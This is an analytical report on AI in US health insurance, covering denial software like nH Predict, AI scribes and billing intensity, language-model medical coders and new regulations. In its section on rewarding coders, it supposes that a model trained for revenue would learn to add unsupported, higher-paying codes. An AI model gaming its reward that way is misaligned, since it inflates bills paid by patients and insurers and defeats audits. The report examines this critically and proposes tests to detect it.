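A low overturn rate doesn't prove that denials were sound, because the insurer decides the first appeal. CVS reversed only 10 percent of the long-term hospital denials that patients appealed, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Those denials may have been sound, or CVS may have been hard to persuade.

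Some rehabilitation stays do fail Medicare's rules. For HHS OIG's *Medicare Hospital Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Requirements*, representatives of the rehabilitation industry reviewed 158 claims and put the error rate in "the high teens to low twenties". They explained why they thought 19 of the claims were proper, and CMS agreed on 14 and disagreed on five. If those claims were typical, a strict reviewer might refuse about one request in five. That is far below even the smaller insurers' refusal rate of 41 percent, though hospitals may also ask plans to authorize stays that they would never bill to traditional Medicare.

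Comparing insurers' overall denial rates requires similar care, because each insurer chooses which services to review. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance denied 4.2 percent. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer that stops reviewing care it nearly always approves will report a higher denial rate, even if it denies no more requests than before. Differences in what insurers review are less likely to explain the gap in denial rates for rehabilitation, because that comparison covers a single expensive service.

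### naviHealth and nursing-home residents

naviHealth handled half of all the nursing-facility requests in the HHS OIG study. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent where insurers handled requests themselves and 9 percent at other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97 percent.

Across all the insurers and contractors, reviewers denied 40 percent of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11 percent of those from everyone else. According to the senators' letter, naviHealth's denial rate for nursing-home residents was nearly 50 percent higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers and more than three times its own rate for other members.

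A long-term resident who has been in the hospital will often return to the same building whether or not her plan pays for skilled care. A reviewer might therefore assume that the staff will look after her anyway, but their help with washing and dressing does not replace daily therapy. More of these residents may also have had conditions that therapy would not improve, although Medicare can cover skilled care that only prevents decline. HHS OIG asked CMS to find out the reason for the difference.

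These studies do not isolate the effect of software. HHS OIG compared companies that differ in their staff, rules and members as well as their software. UnitedHealth says naviHealth's clinicians stopped running nH Predict reports for admission referrals in May 2023, more than a year before the period studied. If so, naviHealth's denials had a 97 percent overturn rate without the use of nH Predict, which the patients allege has a 90 percent error rate.

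The studies also cover only requests for admission, while Gene Lokken, like many of the patients in the earlier cases, lost coverage partway through a stay. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices ending nursing-facility coverage it had issued since 2023, how many members had appealed, and how many had won and then received another notice. Those figures would be much more direct evidence about nH Predict.

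CMS neither accepted nor rejected HHS OIG's recommendations. The recommendations to collect data on each request and to examine why denial rates vary so much remain open, with an update due on December 7, 2026.

### How delays and denials harm patients

The best-documented harm is delay. Denials postponed post-acute care by five to six days on average, according to KFF. The Medicare Rights Center reports that 17 percent of those who appealed a nursing-facility denial waited ten days or more. Many patients wait in the hospital. If the 80-year-old woman with the broken hip had to wait there, she could go another six days without the full therapy program her doctor ordered, and her plan might charge her a daily hospital copayment.

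Delay can matter more when doctors do not yet know what is wrong. In the 2022 review, an insurer delayed a CT scan by five weeks for a patient with endometrial cancer. Doctors needed the scan to see how far the cancer had spread and choose a treatment. Another insurer wanted a 69-year-old with a weak and painful hand to have an X-ray before an MRI. HHS OIG's physicians said an X-ray might miss the injury, and warned that the muscles and ligaments could retract in the meantime. HHS OIG described these dangers but did not track the patients' health afterward.

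The senators' letter cites a systematic review by Murphy and colleagues, published in January 2026, as evidence that delays from needless denials are "associated with measurable patient harm". The association doesn't show how much of the harm the delays caused, because patients who need expensive treatment face more reviews than others and are also sicker to begin with.

Less is known about people who never appeal. They received 82 percent of the nursing-facility denials in June 2024. Some will have recovered well at home, and others may have paid for a facility themselves or gone without care they needed. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar patients whose requests happened to reach strict or lenient reviewers at the same insurer. If patients with strict reviewers returned to the hospital more often, the denials would be the likely reason.

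### Why unappealed mistakes persist

Developers can correct a model only if they learn when it was wrong. HHS OIG's 2022 estimates suggest that appeals would reveal few of these errors. Out of 1,000 denials, about 133 would be wrong, but the insurer would reverse only 28 of them within three months. The insurer's records would list the other 105 as proper denials. If the insurer trained a new model on those records, as CVS trained its approval model on past decisions, the model would learn to refuse the same kinds of patients.

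The few corrections also come disproportionately from people who are able to appeal. Suppose patients with a relative at home appeal more often than those who live alone. A model that uses living situation, as nH Predict does, could then become more accurate for patients with a relative at home while still underestimating the needs of those who live alone.

An insurer has a financial reason to look for wrongful approvals because it pays for each one, whereas a wrongful denial that nobody appeals looks like a saving. To find such denials, an insurer could ask independent physicians to review a few hundred randomly chosen denials each year, much as HHS OIG did.

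More appeals would help too, and language models can now draft an appeal letter in minutes. If patients appealed half of all nursing-facility denials and insurers still reversed 95 percent of those appealed, nearly half of all such denials would be overturned. Insurers would then have much less to gain from issuing doubtful denials.

So far, national figures show no clear effect of such tools on how often members appeal. Members appealed 7.5 percent of prior authorization denials in 2019 and 11 percent in 2021, before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The rate was 11.7 percent in 2023 and 11.5 percent in 2024. For 2025, insurers had to publish the share of appealed denials they reversed but not the number of appeals, so KFF could not calculate the appeal rate.

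The overturn rate for Medicare Advantage was 80.7 percent in 2024 and 67 percent in 2025, but the two rates are not comparable. The 2025 figure covers only nonurgent requests at six large insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrollment. Many weak, machine-written appeals could lower the overturn rate, but these two figures can't establish whether that happened.

Even with a drafting tool, the woman with the broken hip would still have to know that she can appeal and, if her plan ended her coverage during a stay, ask for a fast review by noon the next day.

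## 2023 to 2026: AI scribes, automated coding and the insurers' response

Language models have also changed how doctors and hospitals write the records that insurers base payments on. An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, sometimes with billing codes. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit hospitals. Sixty percent were testing or had fully deployed scribes, and 45 percent were testing or had fully deployed software that assigns codes on its own.

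Doctors have reasons unrelated to billing to want an AI scribe. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* cites a study of 263 clinicians in which the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days of using one.

### From a conversation to a billing level

The scribe transcribes the conversation, picks out the medically relevant parts and arranges them in a note covering what the patient reported, what the doctor found and concluded, and what the doctor plans to do. The doctor is supposed to check the draft before signing it. Some scribes also suggest codes. At a hospital, separate coding software may then read the note, laboratory results and the patient's list of known problems, and propose further diagnoses for the bill.

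Doctors bill an office visit with a returning patient at one of five levels. Since 2021 the level has depended on total time or the difficulty of the medical decisions, and no longer on how much history and examination the note contains. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the current rules. To judge difficulty, the coder grades the problems the doctor addressed, the data the doctor reviewed and the risk of the treatment, then bills the highest level that at least two of the three grades reach.

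Suppose the 80-year-old woman with the broken hip has recovered and sees her family doctor about her blood pressure, which is stable. The doctor renews her pills. They also discuss her chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease, and the doctor tells her to keep using her inhaler. That evening the doctor writes the note from memory and leaves out the COPD, which an AI scribe would have included.

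| | Note from memory | Scribe's note |
|---|---|---|
| Problems addressed | One stable chronic illness (low) | Two stable chronic illnesses (moderate) |
| Data reviewed | None (minimal) | None (minimal) |
| Risk of treatment | Prescription drugs (moderate) | Prescription drugs (moderate) |
| Billing level | 3 | 4 |

Remembering one topic raises the bill by one level, which adds about $50 on average, according to Advisory Board (2026), a health care research company. Level 4 is correct here because the doctor did deal with both illnesses.

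If the patient only mentions her lungs while putting on her coat and the doctor does not respond, the visit should be coded at level 3. But if the scribe still writes "COPD, stable, continue inhaler", the note supports level 4. An auditor who reads only the note can't tell this visit from one in which the doctor addressed her COPD, though the recording would show the difference.

A note written with an AI scribe doesn't have to be longer to bring in more money, because the billing level depends on whether the note contains the facts that the billing rules count. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes written with a scribe were about 690 characters shorter than comparable notes written without one.

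### How scribes can be sold and tuned for revenue

Scribe companies used to advertise mainly the time they saved doctors, but some now advertise higher revenue. Ambience Healthcare said in a July 2025 funding announcement that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance" (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*). Wennberg and colleagues found one scribe company claiming an extra $13,000 per clinician a year, and a seller of coding software advertising a five-to-one return from the first day. Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) mentions a case study in which the scribe Suki raised revenue by as much as $1,000 per provider a month. Companies publicize their most successful customers, so these figures are better evidence of what hospitals hope to buy than of what they usually get.

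The software can bring in this money by recording what the doctor forgot, prompting for a missing detail, or suggesting a diagnosis or billing level for approval. Hospital record systems already prompted doctors to add diagnoses, but an AI scribe can do so while drafting the note that has to support the code. A doctor who is running late may accept the suggestion without much thought.

Whoever sets up the software also decides how readily it makes suggestions. Allison Oakes, Trilliant Health's chief research officer, said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that these tools may be "pushing the envelope a little bit", depending on how they are tuned. A company could tune its software to the claims that insurers accept. Acceptance is a poor proxy for correct coding because insurers pay many claims without reading the note, so software tuned this way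 would tend toward the highest bill that nobody challenges. None of the studies below examined whether any company does this.

### The Blue Cross studies of hospital bills

Wennberg and colleagues work with Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that serves the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They analyzed those insurers' commercial claims for hospital stays from April 2022 through March 2025, and counted a stay as complex if its payment group reflected a complication or accompanying illness. In the 10 percent of hospitals where complex stays grew most, the share of complex stays rose by 13.1 percentage points to 59.8 percent, compared with a rise of 4.2 points at the other hospitals.

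They then looked at one diagnosis in births, anemia from heavy blood loss. Doctors often treat severe cases with a transfusion, which also appears in claims. The table separates hospitals where the share of maternity stays coded with this diagnosis grew by more than 30 percent from the others.

| | Anemia code, spring 2022 | Anemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
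|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the others' rate, so they may at first have been catching up on a diagnosis they used to miss. But they later passed the others by four percentage points. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), whose members manage hospital finances, objects in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors treat many cases with iron or observation alone. He is right that the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis false. More complete coding would mostly add mild cases, which need no transfusion.

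An audit at one hospital system is stronger evidence of unsupported coding. The system's use of the code rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity stays between 2022 and 2024. One of the Blue Cross insurers had its own obstetrician review cases and found that fewer than 20 percent met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If those cases were typical, the code was valid for fewer than 4.7 percent of maternity stays, compared with the 2.9 percent coded before the increase, and nearly all of the growth was unsupported. However, the insurer had money at stake and chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country.

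The brief does not say whether that system used AI. Its case against AI is that coding rose while hospitals were buying these tools, and that the rise was concentrated in a few hospitals and diagnoses. A new manager, a consultant or a conventional documentation campaign could produce the same pattern.

The widely reported national figures come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*. It says about $663 million in inpatient spending "may be tied to AI-powered coding tools", and it tentatively links at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending to aggressive coding. HFMA's report omitted the "may" and said AI-enabled coding drove $2.3 billion in spending.

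To make the connection, the association's analysts identified hospitals that had announced their use of AI, or whose suppliers had announced it, and then looked for other hospitals with similar billing patterns. The second step assumes the link it is meant to prove, since a hospital can code aggressively without AI. The analysts also report that one facility's complexity rating rose by 6.7 percent after it announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent at others in the same state. This finding does include a comparison, but it covers only one facility that switched, and the association does not explain how it chose that facility.

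The added cost is uncertain even for a single diagnosis. The association says the anemia codes added $22 million in one year, while Wennberg and colleagues give the same sum for the whole period they studied.

In September 2026 the association published a new estimate of $942 million for 2023 through 2025, as Emerson (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*. About 70 percent of it came from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into higher-paying groups. According to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), the association noted that such a diagnosis is easy for software to find because a single laboratory value can be enough to suggest it. This mechanism is plausible and suggests a better test, in which an auditor would check whether the laboratory value meets the definition of the disease. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis "lacks the context needed"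 to judge how the tools affect quality, access or spending.

### What happened at clinics that adopted scribes

Trilliant Health, a research company that advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, studied six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. It used claims from all types of insurers for 2018 through 2024. The share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for returning patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones.

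Trilliant had no comparison group, and most of the period it studied came before scribes were common. The billing rules also changed in 2021, in the middle of that period. Trilliant's earlier research found that the level-4 share of visits at physician offices nationwide rose from 38.5 to 45 percent between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase at the six systems would probably have happened without scribes.

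Trilliant nevertheless concludes that the increase probably reflects better documentation. It argues that fraud is unlikely because unrelated health systems or their software suppliers would have had to conspire. That doesn't follow, because clinics that face the same prices can independently start using higher codes, as hospitals did in the 1980s, and a code can be too high without anyone intending fraud.

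Riverside Health, a nine-hospital system in Virginia, began using the scribe Abridge in May 2024. About 450 of its more than 800 clinicians now use it. Riverside reports an 11 percent rise in physicians' relative value units, which measure the time, skill and intensity of their work and help determine their pay. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, Charles Frazier, Riverside's chief medical information officer, attributes the higher coding to more complete notes. He gives the example of a discussion of COPD that a physician forgets to document.

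Riverside did this analysis itself, and Abridge published it. It is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at Riverside could have contributed. The shift in office-visit levels looks too small to account for the whole rise. Among returning patients, level-4 visits grew by 4 percentage points and level-5 visits by 1 point. If five visits in a hundred moved to a higher level and each earned 50 percent more units, the total would rise by about 2.5 percent. Frazier says that doctors did not see more patients, so most of the 11 percent rise remains unexplained.

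The best published evidence comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (2026), a study by Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues of their own institution, the University of California San Francisco (UCSF). It compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, from January 2023 to April 2025. Its difference-in-differences method subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, so a new billing rule that affects everyone cancels out. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

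Adopters gained 1.81 relative value units a week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's prices. They saw 0.8 more patients a week and billed 0.04 more units per visit. Physicians in the sample averaged roughly ten visits a week, so the extra units per visit would account for only about 0.4 of the 1.81 units. On this rough calculation, most of the extra revenue came from seeing more patients rather than billing more for each one.

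This coding effect is much smaller than the sales claims suggest, but it comes from office visits at one academic center, where physicians chose whether to use the scribe. Holmgren and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the extra units reflect more services, accurate coding or upcoding.

Later figures are higher but less informative. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes an October study by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products. In the study, one health system earned $1,004 more per provider a month, about four times the gain at UCSF. Caroline Pearson, the institute's director, said that investors, insurers and providers all agree in private that "scribes are increasing coding intensity". But in April she told Axios that there was not yet good data for 2025, when many more clinics adopted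 scribes.

### Correcting old omissions or adding new errors

Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota raised concerns about AI scribes in *JAMA Health Forum* in January 2026. Neprash explains them in *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the work. The scribes could save money if they keep exhausted doctors from quitting. But many now come with billing tools, and some companies advertise that theirs maximize the number and severity of recorded diagnoses.

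A scribe costs $300 to $500 per user a month, according to Neprash, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year. That is more than the $3,044 UCSF's physicians gained at Medicare's prices. A clinic in that position has a reason to press its doctors to see more patients, as Neprash warns, or to get more revenue from the billing features.

Hospitals and their allies reply that the software is correcting years of under-billing. There is evidence of under-billing. Nassar and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors in Florida billed nearly 9 percent of primary care visits too low, losing about $114 million a year. They also cite federal auditors who found that Medicare improperly paid $6.7 billion for visits in 2010 because of wrong codes or inadequate documentation. More complete notes could therefore reduce under-billing and still add to improper payments.

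The American Hospital Association also argues that hospital patients have become sicker, because the population is aging and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It cites a 5 percent rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals' own codes determine that index, so it would rise whether patients got sicker or hospitals coded more. An aging population also wouldn't explain why anemia codes tripled among new mothers at some hospitals and hardly changed at others.

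Claims data alone can't settle the dispute. The table shows 100 hypothetical visits before a clinic adopts an AI scribe, and two possible results afterward. Each wrong bill is off by one level.

| | Billed too low | Billed too high | Correct | Net change in levels billed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scribe | 20 | 5 | 75 | |
| After, if it corrects omissions | 5 | 5 | 90 | 15 more |
| After, if it inflates bills | 20 | 20 | 60 | 15 more |

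Both clinics collect the same extra money, so an insurer would see the same rise in billing at each. To tell them apart, auditors would have to count errors in both directions without knowing which visits involved a scribe. Dai and colleagues recommend comparing randomly selected recordings with the signed notes, which would catch cases like that of the patient who mentioned her lungs on the way out. Auditors could similarly check hospital diagnoses against laboratory results.

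A clinic could also isolate the effect of the billing features by giving all its doctors the same scribe but turning on the coding suggestions for a random half of them. If bills rose equally in both groups, the fuller notes would be responsible. If they rose mainly where the suggestions were on, auditors would know which codes to examine first. Such trials are feasible, since *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes one that randomly assigned 238 physicians to three groups to test how two scribes affected documentation.

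Nong and Neprash are leading a nationwide study of Medicare claims before and after clinics adopt AI scribes. The study is due to finish in December 2026, according to *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence* (McDill, 2026). It should show how much of any rise in spending comes from extra visits and how much from higher coding, though claims can't show whether the higher codes were right.

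### Which way language-model coders err

A coding model that is right 80 percent of the time could be harmless or expensive, depending on whether its mistakes add codes or omit them. Many papers report only overall accuracy, but two standard measures together show which mistake is more common. Recall is the share of the correct codes that the model finds, and precision is the share of its proposed codes that are correct. Recall divided by precision is the number of codes the model proposes for each code in the answer key, so a ratio above 1 means it proposes too many.

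The figures below come from two 2026 papers. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, by Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, describes a model trained on invented patient records. *LearnActCoder* tests a coding agent that keeps a memory of its past mistakes. The last column is approximate because the papers average their scores differently.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Codes proposed per correct code |
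|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues, automatic answer key | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Cook and colleagues, expert-checked answer key | 0.32 | 0.86 | 2.7 |
| *LearnActCoder*, diagnoses | 0.44 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| *LearnActCoder*, procedures | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.8 |

Language models don't always assign too many codes. The agent in *LearnActCoder* proposed too few procedures, and Cook and colleagues' model looked balanced until experts checked the answers. Even the figure of 2.7 may be too high, because the experts could only accept or reject codes that an automatic process had suggested, so any correct code that the model found but the process had missed counted as a mistake.

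*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that models often code conditions a doctor only suspects, which the rules for outpatient visits discourage. They also code symptoms that another diagnosis already explains, such as difficulty walking in a patient with a slipped disc. According to the paper, extra codes are preferable to missing ones because a human coder can delete a wrong code more easily than notice an absent one. That is sensible if the coder has time to check, but it leads to higher bills if the coder approves the codes without checking them.

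Counting codes also assumes that there is one right answer. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, compared two teams of human coders who coded the same 110 notes. The teams agreed on only 73 percent of the codes, and on only 77 percent after auditors removed every code they considered indefensible. The remaining disagreement was about how much to code, which the paper calls style.

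Shing and colleagues then made coding style adjustable by giving a language model written instructions on ten scales. One scale runs from coding only the patient's main complaint to coding every problem in the record, and another runs from the "lowest defensible" visit level to the "highest supportable". When every scale was set to its most aggressive end, the same model's diagnosis codes matched the human coders' much less closely on all five collections of notes.

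The experiment did not measure money, but it shows how a clinic could raise its bills by asking the software for the highest level the note supports, without retraining it or telling it to enter false codes. Each code might pass an audit even though every judgment call went in the clinic's favor.

Developers can also design a system to err toward lower billing. Nassar and colleagues' system runs three times on each visit and takes a majority vote on each of the three grades. If all three runs disagree on a grade, it uses the lowest. Their results give only the share of exact matches, so readers can't tell how often the system billed too high. The task is also hard for people, as two expert coders disagreed on 56 percent of the 117 visits used to develop the system.

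Language models can both write and check medical bills. In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) gave four models 36 invented cases, 27 of which they should not have approved. Working alone, one model approved 14 of those 27, another approved two, and the other two approved none. Hölter and colleagues then had ordinary software apply the fixed rules and required the model to quote the exact words in the record that supported each item. The worst model's wrong approvals fell from 14 to five, but one of the other models went from none to one.

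### Rewarding a model for accuracy or for revenue

Several of these models learned from examples. Others also learned by reinforcement, like the robot arm that flipped the Lego block, so their rewards matter. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained a model to assign hospital stays to diagnosis-related groups. In one version, the model earned 2 points for the right group, 1.5 for getting only the principal diagnosis right and 0.5 for getting only the level of complication right. It lost 1.5 points for a group that does not exist.

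In the earlier hip replacement example, a major complication added about $5,480 to the payment. A model trained this way would earn 1.5 points whether it wrongly added the complication or wrongly left it out, so its reward would not favor the more expensive mistake. A reward based on payment would favor adding the complication every time, unless the developers also penalized unsupported codes.

*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) also used reward-based training, and found that it helped most when the model had to choose among the full range of codes instead of the 50 most common. It measured success by agreement with the codes on file. If those codes came from a hospital that billed aggressively, a model could learn to do the same without being rewarded for revenue.

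No published experiment appears to have rewarded a language-model coder for revenue and then checked its codes against the records. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a simulation in which hospitals can change how they code, which patients they accept, how long patients wait and how much effort they put into care. Under pressure to make a profit, the simulated hospitals upcoded and favored simple cases. When stricter audits stopped the upcoding, the selection of simple cases more than doubled.

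This suggests that an insurer that polices codes successfully may push the problem elsewhere. But Wang and colleagues built the opportunities for gaming into the simulation, so their results can't show whether a real coding model would find them. A fairly easy direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same notes, reward one for accuracy and the other for payment, and have auditors compare the results.

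### Automatic downcoding

Dai and colleagues report that, since October 2025, Cigna has automatically cut many level-4 and level-5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, and that Aetna Better Health applies similar reviews. Advisory Board reports that many insurers look for "outlier" bills at these levels and pay them one level lower.

The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often make these cuts without reading the medical record and often reverse them when the provider appeals. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, answers that upcoding by providers adds billions of dollars in wasteful spending.

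Suppose an insurer pays 100 of a doctor's level-4 visits at level 3 and saves $50 on each. If 70 of the visits deserved level 4, the insurer has underpaid the doctor by $3,500 and rightly withheld $1,500. The doctor can appeal by sending the notes, but if each appeal costs more than $50 in staff time, the doctor loses money even on appeals that are certain to succeed. As with Cigna's PxDx denials, the insurer can keep most of the savings whether or not the lower payments were correct.

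A rule based on outliers can also penalize a doctor who bills many high-level visits because their patients are unusually ill, and miss one who exaggerates moderately and stays below the cutoff. Because the rule only lowers payments, it doesn't correct the underpayment when a doctor forgets the COPD and bills level 3.

These programs could also change the result at UCSF, where scribes did not lead to more denials. That study ended six months before Cigna's policy began. A study that counts only full denials could also miss the insurers' response, because an insurer that pays for a visit at a lower level hasn't denied the claim.

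Insurers can instead reduce the fees they pay all doctors when contracts come up for renewal. If half the doctors in a network use scribes and raise their bills by 4 percent, the insurer's costs go up by 2 percent, which it could recover by cutting all fees by about 2 percent. Doctors with scribes would still earn about 2 percent more than before, while those without would earn about 2 percent less for the same billing. Dai and colleagues worry that the losers would include small practices and clinics for the poor, which can least afford the software. The cut would also give doctors without scribes a reason to buy one.

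At a workshop held by the Peterson institute, insurers and providers agreed that coding had intensified. The institute concluded that AI was raising costs and adding to the back-and-forth over prior authorization. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that companies that sell billing tools blame the payment system instead of AI.

### Who bears the cost

In employer insurance, higher bills eventually raise premiums for employers and workers. The accounting firm PwC expects medical costs in commercial insurance to grow by up to 9 percent in 2027 and names AI documentation and coding among the main contributors. According to Fortune (2026), PwC ranks AI first among new pressures on costs, but older causes still matter more.

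Patients with a high deductible or no insurance may owe the entire difference between level 3 and level 4. Neprash describes how a preventive checkup could also lead to an unexpected bill. If the scribe records a complaint that came up during the checkup, the clinic may bill for a visit about a medical problem.

In Medicare Advantage, the COPD in the woman's note raises the doctor's bill for the visit and may also bring in money by raising her risk score. After adopting its scribe, Riverside reported 14 percent more diagnoses that count toward risk scores. The plan could pay her doctor for a level-3 visit and still report the COPD to Medicare.

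## 2023 to 2026: rules on AI in coverage decisions, and Medicare's savings-based trial

Patients suing over denial software have had to base their cases mainly on their insurers' promises. Since 2023, federal and state regulators have made rules about the coverage decision itself, usually requiring that a clinician make any denial. Meanwhile, Medicare has begun a trial in which technology companies earn money when they refuse requests for care.

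### Medicare's rules for private plans

CMS issued the main federal rule, CMS-4201-F, in April 2023, and it has applied to coverage since January 2024. A Medicare Advantage plan must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. It may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish them with the supporting evidence. When the plan decides whether care is necessary, it must consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. An unpublished limit like the one used in 2019 to deny a $112 walker to a patient with post-polio syndrome would be hard to defend under this rule.

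In February 2024 CMS explained how the rule applies to algorithms. A plan may use one to assist with a decision, but the plan must make sure the decision follows Medicare's rules. In one example, which closely resembles nH Predict, software forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. The plan can't end coverage because of the forecast alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies.

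If the 80-year-old woman with the broken hip has a forecast of 17 days, her plan cannot stop paying on day 17 because of the forecast alone. The guidance does not stop the plan from using the forecast to decide when to review her case, so if she recovers slowly, the plan could still review it repeatedly from day 17 onwards.

CMS proposed another rule in November 2024 that would have required plans to provide services equitably whether people or automated systems made the decisions. It left that proposal out of the final rule in April 2025. The final rule confirmed that patients can appeal decisions a plan makes during their care, and limited plans' power to reopen hospital admissions they had approved. Since January 2026, under a separate rule, plans have had seven days to answer a standard request and must give a specific reason for each denial.

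CMS said it would check compliance with the 2023 rule in its 2024 audits. The inspector general's figures from June 2024, six months after the rule took effect, show that insurers were still reversing 95 percent of the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed. In July 2026 lawmakers advanced a reform of prior authorization in Medicare Advantage that Eydis (2026), in *Medicare’s mixed message for spine and orthopedic practices*, calls the most significant in years.

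### What the states demand

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on medical grounds. Any software used must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. The law doesn't cover Medicare Advantage, where federal law governs coverage decisions, or employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

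Several states have since passed their own versions.

| Law and starting date | Who decides a medical denial | Other main demands |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, January 2025 | A licensed clinician | Written policies, periodic checks of the software, state inspection |
| Texas SB 815, September 2025 | A person, because software may not decide "wholly or partly" | State audits at any time |
| Maryland HB 820, October 2025 | A clinician, because software may not deny care | Quarterly checks, reports to the state on AI's use in denials |
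| Nebraska LB 77, January 2026 | Software may not be the sole basis | Disclosure to the state, providers, patients and the public |
| Arizona HB 2175, July 2026 | The insurer's medical director, case by case | No relying solely on someone else's recommendation |

Nebraska's law seems to be worded so that a doctor can read a program's recommendation and agree with it, if the doctor had any other basis for the denial. Under the wording of Texas's law, a patient in the same situation could argue that the software had partly made the decision. Through disclosure, patients learn that software was involved but not whether it was wrong. Maryland's reports could be more useful, because the state could compare how often insurers reverse denials made with and without AI.

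Federal politicians have tried to restrict such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' rules remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. Congress was still considering AI legislation in May 2026, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

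### What a human reviewer can catch

A clinician who has to approve each denial can catch obvious mistakes and has a license to lose. The requirement also makes denials more expensive to issue, which discourages doubtful ones. But many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna's doctors were spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each PxDx denial. The law is meant to secure a doctor's judgment, but auditors can check for a signature more easily. If they check only for that, an insurer can pass the audit without a doctor having considered the case.

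Even conscientious experts can defer to a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 45 percent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

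If insurance reviewers did as well as those experienced radiologists, they would correct 45 of every 100 wrong recommendations to refuse care. They might do better, because a therapist's note can show more clearly than an X-ray that a recommendation is wrong. They might do worse if they have a savings target, which the radiologists did not, or if agreeing with the program takes one click while disagreeing requires a written explanation.

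The state laws also have few rules about which cases reach the reviewer. Former EviCore employees described how the company could raise its cutoff to send its doctors more requests to deny. Even if it did so, a doctor would still make every denial. naviHealth's length-of-stay target applied to coordinators, who could not deny care.

A regulator could test a reviewer by adding old cases with known answers to the usual workload and attaching a wrong recommendation to some of them. The share of wrong recommendations the reviewer rejected would show how much protection the review gives. An insurer could also hide the software's recommendation from a random half of its reviewers and compare the two groups' decisions. None of the five state laws specifically requires either test.

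In *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) see real benefits in using AI for prior authorization and claims, but find that neither insurers' nor providers' internal governance has done enough to ensure responsible use. Their concerns include what the "humans in the loop" do in practice, how little users understand the tools, and how hard the resulting decisions are to explain. In a survey by state insurance regulators of 93 health insurers in 16 states, published in 2025, 84 percent said they used AI or machine learning in some part of their business.

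### How Medicare's trial works

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model brings prior authorization to people in traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It began on January 1, 2026 and runs to the end of 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the history of traditional Medicare. The model covers 13 services, or 41 when counted more finely, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

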